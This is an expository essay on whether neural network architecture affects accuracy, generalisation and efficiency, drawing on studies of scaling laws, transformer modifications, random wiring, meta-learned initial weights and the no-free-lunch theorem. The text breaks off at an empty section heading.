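# Does Neural Network Architecture Matter? Accuracy, Robustness and Energy Use

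## What a network's architecture is and how its effects are measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds the results to a constant (a bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones.

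A network's architecture is the part of its design that is settled before training begins: the layers, which neurons connect to which, and where the same weight is used in several places. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) uses the word in much the same way. The architecture does not include the training data, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes; AdamW and Muon are common examples) or the training schedule, which sets how long training lasts and how large its steps are. Measured accuracy depends on all four, and an experimenter who changes only the architecture has not necessarily isolated its effect, because good optimiser settings for one design may be poor ones for another.

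### Five kinds of network

In a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, each neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the previous layer, and each connection has its own weight. The network takes in an image as one long list of pixel values. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Scaling MLPs* that the order of this list does not affect the learning problem, as long as it is the same for every image.

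A convolutional network connects each neuron only to a small patch of the previous layer, often three positions by three. It reuses the same small block of weights, called a filter, at every position. Each filter produces one value per position, so a layer with 64 filters turns an image into a stack of 64 maps.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights at every step. At each step it computes a hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state, as *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) describes for recurrent language models. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second store, the cell state, and gates that control it. A gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. One gate sets how much of the old cell state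 to keep, and another sets how much new content to add.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be fragments of words or patches of an image. In its attention layers, three weight matrices shared by all positions turn each token $i$ into three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$, where $w_{ij}$ is large when query $i$ matches key $j$. Every token can connect to every other (in most language models, to every earlier one), and the strength of each connection is computed from the input rather than stored as a weight. A small fully connected network, also shared by all positions, then processes each token separately. Because attention compares all pairs of tokens, the computation it requires grows with the square of the sequence length.

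Attention and recurrence are closely related, and Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) write both in one notation in *Linear Attention Architectures*. If the exponential that attention uses to score a match is replaced with a plain product of (suitably transformed) keys and queries, the sum over earlier tokens reduces to a matrix of fixed size, $W_i = W_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$. The layer updates this matrix once per token and reads it out as $y_i = W_i q_i$, so the computation per token no longer depends on the length of the text. However, everything the layer retains has to fit into $W$, where stored items start to interfere with one another. Hybrid models mix layers of both types.

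A mixture of experts is usually a transformer with one change. A layer has several small networks with separate weights (the experts) instead of a single one to process tokens, and a scoring layer sends each token to only a few of them. All positions share the same experts. The total number of weights can grow many times over while the amount of calculation per token barely changes, so "size" is ambiguous for these models.

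### Counting the weights

A layer that turns a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, into 64 features at each position has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs and 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 outputs. Not counting biases, a fully connected layer needs one weight for every input-output pair, or 201,326,592 weights, while a convolution with 3 × 3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728.

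Part of this reduction comes from cutting connections. If each output value depends only on a 3 × 3 patch, it has 27 inputs instead of 3,072, and the total falls to about 1.77 million. The rest comes from using the same weights at all 1,024 positions. Both reductions rest on the assumption that the information that matters in an image lies in neighbouring pixels, and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting anywhere. In *Can Attention Enable MLPs To Catch Up With CNNs?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021) credit the success of convolutional networks chiefly to this assumption, but note that it also makes them worse at relating distant parts of an image.

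A fully connected layer could compute the same function as a convolution. Bachmann and colleagues give the weight matrix for a 2 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 filter. Four of its twelve entries are zero, and the other eight are four numbers that each appear twice. But Roberts and Yaida observe that training is very unlikely to arrive at such a pattern unless the designer imposes it. So besides saving storage, the convolution rules out a vast number of functions that would fit the training images just as well.

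An inductive bias is anything that makes learning favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. An inductive bias built into the architecture is called a structural prior. Inductive biases can also come from the optimiser or from training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. A convolution's structural prior has an exact form, called equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. If $T$ shifts an image sideways, a convolution $f$ satisfies $f(Tx) = T f(x)$, except at the image's edges. Some other networks are designed to be equivariant to rotations. A vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, shares weights across patches but is not guaranteed to be equivariant to shifts.

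### Several questions in one

"Does architecture matter?" combines several questions whose answers can differ. One is about expressivity, which is whether any setting of the weights makes the network compute the right function. Even if one does, training may fail to find it, and a function that fits the training examples may still fail on new inputs if the examples were few. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) organises its survey of deep learning theory around these three problems (approximation, optimisation and generalisation) and treats robustness and scaling as further questions that do not reduce to them. Robustness concerns small changes to the input, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. Scaling concerns how fast the loss falls as networks, data and computing power grow. Another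 question is how much time, memory and energy the finished network needs to run.

An architecture's effect can depend on what is measured. Convolution adds no expressivity, since a fully connected layer can compute anything a convolutional layer can, but it greatly improves generalisation. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the best fully connected network that Bachmann and colleagues trained from scratch got 75.4% right, against 93.2% for a standard convolutional network. After pretraining on about 12 million other images, a deeper fully connected network reached 94.2%, so the gap depended heavily on the amount of training data.

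In other cases, architecture mainly affects training time. Cerruti and colleagues trained language models of about 350 million parameters (weights and biases) on 15 billion tokens. With the AdamW optimizer, an ordinary transformer finished at a loss of 2.413 and a purely recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet at 2.433. This gap is small, and each design was trained only once. But on sequences of 32,000 tokens, a training step took 3.37 seconds for the transformer and 0.96 seconds for the recurrent network. The choice between them could therefore seem nearly unimportant to someone who cares only about loss at moderate length, but not to someone who trains on long documents.

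### What makes a comparison fair

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, gives a rule for comparing families of architectures that holds well outside physics. Every family gets the same budget. For each one, researchers search over network size, amount of data, ratio of width to depth, learning rate (the size of the training steps) and batch size (the number of examples per step) for the combination that reaches the lowest loss within that budget. They then compare these best results. The families need not have equal parameter counts or equal numbers of training steps, because values that suit one family may waste the budget for another.

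The budget can be arithmetic operations, processor hours, energy or the number of distinct training examples, and which of two architecture families performs better may depend on this choice. A structural prior that helps when examples are scarce often requires extra computation, so under a compute budget a simpler architecture can use the saved computation to train on more data. For robustness, the tuning also has to cover adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss.

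Researchers usually break the rule by tuning a new design carefully and comparing it with a published figure for the old one. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) showed how misleading this can be. It compared designs by their perplexity on a small collection of news text; perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The published figures were 78.4 for an LSTM with 24 million weights, 65.4 for a newer recurrent highway network and 64.0 for a recurrent design found by automated search. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom then gave each design the same parameter budget and the same automatic tuner. The LSTM scored 58.3, the design found by search 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Some of the LSTM's gain was strictly architectural, since the new version used one table of word vectors for both input and output, and without that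 sharing it scored 63.2. Still, the LSTM went from last to first, and the paper attributes the apparent differences between recurrent designs to trainability and regularisation (measures against overfitting), with little difference in underlying capacity.

New architectures are still being compared with lightly tuned older ones. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations whose creators published baseline scores as lightly tuned examples, but researchers have since treated those scores as the ones to beat. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of the baseline designs, a Fourier neural operator, trying tens of configurations per dataset under the original limit of 12 hours per run. The error fell below both published figures for this type of network on 15 of 17 tasks, and on six tasks it was less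 than a tenth of the published error for the same design. On those six, a new architecture with a fifth of the published error would have looked like a large advance but would still have done worse than the retuned old one. Pincha and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about which design is best, since they did not retune the convolutional baselines.

Optimiser settings can also distort comparisons between architectures, in a way that is harder to notice. In the language-model experiments of Cerruti and colleagues, the recurrent designs did best with AdamW at a learning rate near 0.001, while the transformer did best near 0.0003, so using the same rate for both would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Switching the transformer from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss from 2.413 to 2.349, and keeping AdamW but switching to a hybrid recurrent design lowered it to 2.348. These results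 are so close that the loss alone doesn't show whether an improvement came from the optimiser or the architecture.

Full tuning takes many training runs (Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials for a single LSTM), so large surveys often use one training recipe for every design. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, did this for a long list of proposed changes to the transformer and found that many brought no improvement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did the same with 19 newer variants at 1.2 billion parameters. They also trained the unmodified baseline with three random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. After correction for the number of tests, only two variants beat the baseline, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion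 parameters with all three seeds tried. This is good evidence that most changes do not help when added to an existing recipe, but weaker evidence about what each could do at its best, because the researchers tuned nothing per variant and the recipe presumably suits the standard design.

The apparent size of an architecture's effect can depend on the measure used. In the same experiments, replacing the usual attention weighting with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score on twelve reasoning and knowledge benchmarks by 16 percentage points.

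### Scaling laws

A comparison at one size leaves open whether the gap would widen or close at a larger one. For that, researchers train many networks of different sizes and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 language models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

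$L$ is the loss, which for a language model is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the inherent unpredictability of text. The term $A/N^a$ is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and $B/D^b$ is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

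The 2022 fit contained an error because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and obtained $E$ = 1.82, $A$ = 482, $a$ = 0.348, $B$ = 2,085 and $b$ = 0.366. With these values, a network of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53 when the terms are added before rounding. A network with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, takes a hundred times the compute and has a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15, or about 2.13.

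Architecture can affect the formula's coefficients, $A$ and $B$, or its exponents, $a$ and $b$. A design that halved $A$ and $B$ would halve both penalties at every scale. Researchers can express this advantage as a compute multiplier (how many times more compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss). If a design instead raised $a$ or $b$, its advantage would grow as networks got larger. Architecture can also be a variable in the formula. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fits a version whose exponents can vary with the logarithm of the number of experts.

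The law can also be used to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. For each parameter and token, two operations compute the output and four compute the corrections. Minimising $L$ with $C$ fixed gives the condition $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$, so the best $N$ grows as $C^{b/(a+b)}$ and the ratio $D/N$ grows as $C^{(a-b)/(a+b)}$. This ratio hardly changes because the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. In the corrected fit, it is around 20 tokens per parameter. A fair comparison requires a separate calculation for each family. Bachmann and colleagues found, for instance, that fully connected networks do best when a larger share of the budget goes to data than in other designs.

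Fitted exponents can be unreliable. An influential 2020 study estimated that the best network size grows as $C^{0.73}$, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly $C^{0.5}$. *How to scale your HEP ML models* lists uneven tuning and mismatched schedules among the causes of the difference. Leaving out the floor $E$ also makes the exponents much too small, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). Extrapolating from the fits is even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Such curves could reliably rank two architectures far beyond the measured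 range only if the architectures differed by a lot.

### Three positions

Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether architecture matters. Some think the choice is close to arbitrary, because with enough data and compute almost any sensible architecture performs about as well as any other. Others think learning needs built-in structure, because examples alone never single out the right function, and a network without suitable assumptions would need more examples than anyone can supply. A third group thinks different architectures learn much the same function but need very different amounts of data, compute and energy to do so.

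## The case that structure is close to arbitrary

The serious case for treating structure as close to arbitrary is that once a network is large and trainable, the details of its structure have little effect on how well it performs, and that researchers would do more good by working on data and computing power instead. Few researchers would defend the stronger claim that any arrangement of neurons will do. The oldest support for the milder view is a theorem about what networks can represent.

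### The universal approximation theorem

Take a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of $N$ neurons. It turns an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x + \theta_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights and bias of neuron $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight on its output. The activation function $\sigma$, the fixed nonlinear function inside each neuron, is sigmoidal, meaning it tends to 0 as its input goes to $-\infty$ and to 1 as its input goes to $+\infty$. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proves that if $\sigma$ is also continuous, then for every continuous function $f$ on the cube $[0,1]^n$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of $N$ and the weights gives $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point of the cube. The result for classification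 is slightly weaker, because the correct label jumps at the border between two classes and $G$ cannot jump. A network can come within $\varepsilon$ of the correct label everywhere except on a region of volume less than $\varepsilon$.

Two years later, Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) extended the result to any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function. He concluded that this power comes from "the multilayer feedforward architecture itself" and not from the choice of activation function. Polynomial activation functions do fail, because if $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, then $G$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$, however many neurons it has. Mathematicians later showed that polynomials are the only exceptions among reasonably well-behaved activation functions, so the result also covers the unbounded function $\max(0, t)$,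 which many current networks use.

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some continuous function cannot be approximated by such sums. Two standard theorems (Hahn–Banach and Riesz) then give a nonzero weighting $\mu$ of the points of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, under which the output of every possible neuron cancels out, meaning that $\int \sigma(w^\top x + \theta)\, d\mu(x) = 0$ for every $w$ and $\theta$. Multiplying $w$ and $\theta$ by ever larger numbers steepens the sigmoid into a step, equal to 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so $\mu$ must also cancel out over each side of any flat cut through the cube. Sums of steps can approximate any wave running across the cube, so $\mu$ cancels against every sine and cosine too. By Fourier analysis, $\mu$ must then be zero everywhere, which contradicts its being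 nonzero.

The argument never constructs a network, so it does not show how large $N$ has to be. The size needed depends heavily on the function. Cybenko suspected that the overwhelming majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", but Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found that the squared error is at most a constant divided by $N$ if the first moment of the function's Fourier transform is bounded (roughly, if the function does not vary too quickly).

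The theorem covers only what a network can represent, not whether training would find the right weights or how many examples that would take. Sums of sines and cosines can also approximate every continuous function, as Cybenko points out, so this property does little to separate good learners from bad ones. The theorem does remove one reason why structure might have mattered, because a plain fully connected network can approximate any continuous target on inputs of a fixed size.

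### "The Bitter Lesson"

A better-known argument comes from the history of AI research. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available over slightly more time than a typical research project lasts.
2. Building human knowledge of a problem into a system helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can hold back further progress.
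3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
4. The two approaches could in principle coexist, but in practice they compete for researchers' time.

He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered.

Sutton's evidence is a series of cases. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with deep learning. These cases are hard to dismiss, but Sutton picked them, they all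 went the same way, and the essay doesn't count the cases in which built-in knowledge kept helping.

Sutton's essay also leaves room for architecture to matter. He argues against building in knowledge of a domain by hand, and he judges methods by whether they keep improving with more computation. Architectures can differ a great deal by that standard, so someone who accepts his argument has a reason to care which one they use. His account of vision shows this. He writes that the winning networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is a structural prior. A few lines later he lists space and symmetries among the things that researchers should stop trying to build in. The two passages are consistent only if his objection depends on how much is built in. A convolution leaves training to find the patterns, so it builds in much less than a hand-made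 edge detector does.

### Reshaping and modifying transformers

Experiments that changed the structure provide more direct evidence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web text with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting word and position vectors. By that count, a standard transformer has about $12 \times \text{depth} \times \text{width}^2$ parameters, so they could vary depth and width while keeping the total fixed. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, clearly departed from the common trend.

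However, making up a 3% difference in loss can take substantially more parameters or compute. In the same study's fit, loss falls only as $N^{-0.076}$, so doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. To catch up, a network that is 3% behind would need nearly 50% more parameters or, using the study's exponent for compute, about 80% more training compute. Shape still has a weak effect compared with that of scale over the enormous range the study covers.

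Later work has partly confirmed the finding. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) generally supports it for pretraining, but also reports that depth had an unusually strong effect on how well models later did at specific tasks. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) disputes it outright, arguing that depth and width have very different scaling exponents and that transformers should be wider rather than deeper. If the exponents do differ, the best ratio of depth to width would change as models grow.

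In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues changed much more than the proportions. They started from a transformer with 223 million parameters and reimplemented dozens of published modifications in one codebase, with nearly the same training settings for all. They pretrained each variant on web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately on translation. Their results on depth agree with those of Kaplan and colleagues, as the final loss varied by only 1.4% between 6 and 24 layers at a fixed parameter count.

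The unmodified transformer finished at a loss of 1.838. Some small changes helped. SwiGLU, a gated activation function, lowered the loss to 1.789, and RMS normalisation, a simpler way of rescaling the values between layers, lowered it to 1.821. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.1 billion weights, reached 1.758 with about the same number of operations as the baseline. Most of the more ambitious redesigns did worse. Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the helpful changes were minor, added parameters or computation, or came from the codebase they were using. They suspect that many published gains depend on details of implementation.

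They also checked whether faulty reimplementations or poor settings could explain the failures. They wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. To test the settings, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. They tested only one design out of dozens this way, so poor settings may still explain some of the other failures.

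Several of these modifications made the model clearly worse, so the lack of gains doesn't show that structure is arbitrary. Replacing attention with a convolution whose filter depends on the current token raised the final loss by 11%. How much a modification hurt performance also depended on the task. One variant, the random Synthesizer, replaces attention's comparison of queries and keys with a synthetic pattern of connections. It scored 26.44 on translation, almost the same as the baseline's 26.62, but 54.3 on the language understanding benchmark, where the baseline scored 71.7.

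The 2026 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern. Their baseline already included SwiGLU, so it had some of the improvements found in 2021. At 1.2 billion parameters, five of their variants were significantly worse than the baseline and two beat it. When they retrained a selection at 3 billion parameters, all seven promising variants that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points on average benchmark accuracy. All seven comparisons rely on a single baseline run, but scores at the smaller size varied by only about 0.2 points from run to run, so an unlucky baseline probably doesn't fully explain the gains. Most small changes to the standard transformer seem to make little difference, while a few help slightly and some make it much worse.

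### Random wiring and random search

If structure is close to arbitrary, a design drawn at random should do about as well as a careful one. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, tested this on ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They generated random graphs of 32 nodes using three classical methods from graph theory. The Erdős–Rényi method connects each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. The Barabási–Albert method adds new nodes that are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many connections. The Watts–Strogatz method starts with a ring in which each node is connected to its nearest neighbours, then redirects some of the connections at random.

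Xie and colleagues turned a graph into a network by numbering the nodes and making every connection run from the lower number to the higher, so that no signal could loop back. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a convolution and sends copies of the result along its outgoing connections. The connections add almost no computation, so networks with very different wiring need nearly the same amount.

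The best recipe, a version of Watts–Strogatz, averaged 79.0% accuracy over five random networks. ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that uses a similar amount of computation, got 77.1%. The random networks had about a quarter more weights and extra regularisation, which may explain part of their advantage. But they were clearly competitive, and accuracy varied little between networks drawn from the same recipe, with a standard deviation across five draws of usually 0.2 to 0.4 points.

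Around the same time, other researchers were questioning neural architecture search, in which a program searches a large set of candidate designs (the search space) for the best one. Many papers had skipped an obvious check, which is to pick candidates at random and keep the best. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a version of this random search in which the candidates share one set of weights to save training time. They also found that none of the published search methods they surveyed was exactly reproducible. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) cites their work as showing that random search can be very competitive. It adds that in a well-designed search space, even random sampling with no selection can do well.

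*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) scores each neural architecture search (NAS) method by its improvement over the average randomly sampled design from the same space. In one widely used space, the designs' accuracies were so close that changing the random seed could change their ranking. Training tricks affected reported accuracy the most, and the hand-designed overall layout mattered more than the operations found by the search.

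Search is sometimes worthwhile. *NAS-FAS* (2020) applied it to face anti-spoofing, the task of telling a live face from a photograph or other fake, and search beat random sampling in all four search spaces tested. The choice of space still had a large influence, and in the two spaces built around a specialised convolution, even the worst designs performed reasonably well.

### Indifference within a family

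These results are limited as evidence for the general view because, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, their networks are random but "not 'prior free'". Every node performs the same kind of convolution, and the networks process an image in stages that halve its resolution and double the number of channels, as in ResNet. The random graph determines only which convolutions feed into which others. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) reuses the design for chest X-rays and describes the same overall layout, with random blocks stacked between an ordinary convolutional front end and a classifier.

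The same goes for search spaces. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that designers usually build them from what they know about successful hand-made networks. In a popular search space, a network is a chain of small modules called cells. Each cell takes its input from the two cells before it and has five nodes, each of which combines two earlier outputs. If nearly every network in such a space works, random search will look as good as a compute-heavy algorithm. From that we can conclude that the designers chose the space well, but we learn very little about structures outside it.

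Even among randomly wired networks, the overall pattern of the wiring matters. With training time and computation matched, networks from the best random recipe averaged 73.8% accuracy and those from the worst averaged 70.7%. That gap is several times larger than the variation between networks from either recipe. So individual connections may be close to arbitrary even though the statistics of the whole graph matter.

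Differences between families of architectures can be even larger. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the fully connected network of Bachmann and colleagues was almost 18 points less accurate than a convolutional one. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, and the LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as the transformers did but were worse on later ones. Someone who thinks structure is close to arbitrary could reply that such gaps come from too little data, which experiments with large fully connected image networks test. Unless this or a similar explanation holds, the random-wiring and random-search results support only the narrower claim that details matter little within a family that already works.

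### Learned starting weights

One study does compare very different families, and its results are among the best evidence for the view. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether a network's starting weights could supply the inductive bias that its architecture lacks. Training normally starts from random weights. They instead used meta-learning, which tunes the starting weights $\theta$ on many small tasks so that the network can pick up a new one quickly. For each task, the network takes a single step on a few examples,

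$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ holds a separate learned step size for every weight. The procedure then measures the error of $\theta'$ on fresh examples of the same task and adjusts both $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to lower it. In all, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and transformer models.

The gaps shrank most on a simple concept-learning task, in which a network infers a rule such as "red and striped" from labelled pictures. With ten examples, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 84.2% across architectures when the starting weights were random, and from 93.5% to 94.6% when they were learned.

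Results on handwritten characters were more mixed. The network gets five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and has to classify new examples of them, so guessing would get 5% right.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, one step | Learned start, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
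| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer was barely better than guessing from a random start, but came within about five points of the convolutional network from a learned one. The LSTM stayed far behind. The last column gives the accuracy when meta-learning used only ancient alphabets. With these less varied tasks, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost five, so the convolutional network's built-in structure made up for much of the missing variety.

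Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights. Their results show that an inductive bias need not be built into the architecture, but each model had to acquire that bias through at least 10,000 rounds of meta-training, with four related tasks per round. The learned starting weights therefore amount to a structural prior learned from data.

Networks may not be able to apply what they acquire this way to unfamiliar problems. In a third experiment, they had to work out a remainder function, such as the remainder on division by 7, from noisy examples. After meta-training on divisors from 1 to 20, every architecture failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40. An LSTM that read the numbers in binary had the lowest error on the familiar divisors. On the new ones, its mean squared error was 113 after its single step, even with every number from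 0 to 99 as an example. By comparison, an LSTM with random starting weights got down to 22 in ten ordinary training steps. Plots from a similar LSTM show that it failed by fitting curves like those of the divisors it had trained on, although the examples clearly called for a different curve.

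## The case that learning needs built-in structure

Any finite training set is consistent with a huge number of functions that give different outputs for new inputs. Researchers who think learning needs built-in structure argue that much of the basis for choosing among these functions has to come from the architecture. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples, which Wolpert proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

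### The no-free-lunch theorem

There are eight possible three-bit inputs, and $2^8 = 256$ ways to give each a true label of 0 or 1. In an example much like one in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), a learner has seen the labels of six inputs, all of them 0, and has to predict the labels of 110 and 111. Four of the 256 labelings are consistent with the labels it has seen.

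| True labels of 110 and 111 | Learner that predicts 0 and 0 | Learner that predicts 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 and 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Every pair of predictions averages 50%, even the seemingly sensible choice of two more 0s. The six labels already seen do not change this average.

Wolpert's theorem extends the result to any finite set of inputs and any training set that leaves some of them out. If all possible labellings get equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the unseen inputs. Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the algorithm that predicts it best. Averaged over all labellings, cross-validation does no better on the unseen inputs than "anti-cross-validation", which means choosing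 the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst.

Equal weighting amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a fair coin flip, whatever the learner has already seen. No algorithm could learn anything if that were true, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and does not advocate it. He concludes that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to.

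A weaker statement, which needs no averaging, is that for every rule that turns data into predictions, there is a problem on which it does no better than chance while some other rule does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this version. It is enough to show that every learner needs an inductive bias, and that any such bias will make it fail on some problems another learner could solve.

The theorem treats a learner as a single map from data to predictions, regardless of where its bias comes from, so it does not show that the bias has to be in the architecture. The claim that architecture in particular matters needs other evidence.

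### Networks that can fit anything

An architecture can supply a bias by making most functions impossible to represent. Classical learning theory relies on restrictions of this kind. If a learner chooses from a small enough set of functions and has enough examples, the training error of every function in the set is close to its error on new data, so a good fit to the training data reliably indicates a good fit to new data. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that modern networks choose from sets so large that these guarantees are too weak to be useful.

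Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained ordinary image networks on the result, without retuning anything. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than chance. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

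Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as any of their networks had. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
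|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100.0% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 50.5% |

All four networks can memorise arbitrary labels, so limited capacity can't explain why any of them generalises, or why some generalise much better than others. At similar sizes, and with near-perfect fits to the same true labels, the best convolutional network beat the fully connected ones by more than 33 points in test accuracy. Adding random crops and weight decay raised its accuracy by only about 3 points. The experiment is famous as a problem for classical theory, but it is also good evidence that structure matters. It suggests that convolution helps by making some fits more likely than others, since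 bad fits remain possible. Some of the gap was due to training, since the fully connected network of Bachmann and colleagues later did much better, though still well short of a convolutional one.

A network trained on random labels memorises them, but it also learns properties of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second because the networks had learned these properties. In other settings it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

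### A provable gap between two architectures

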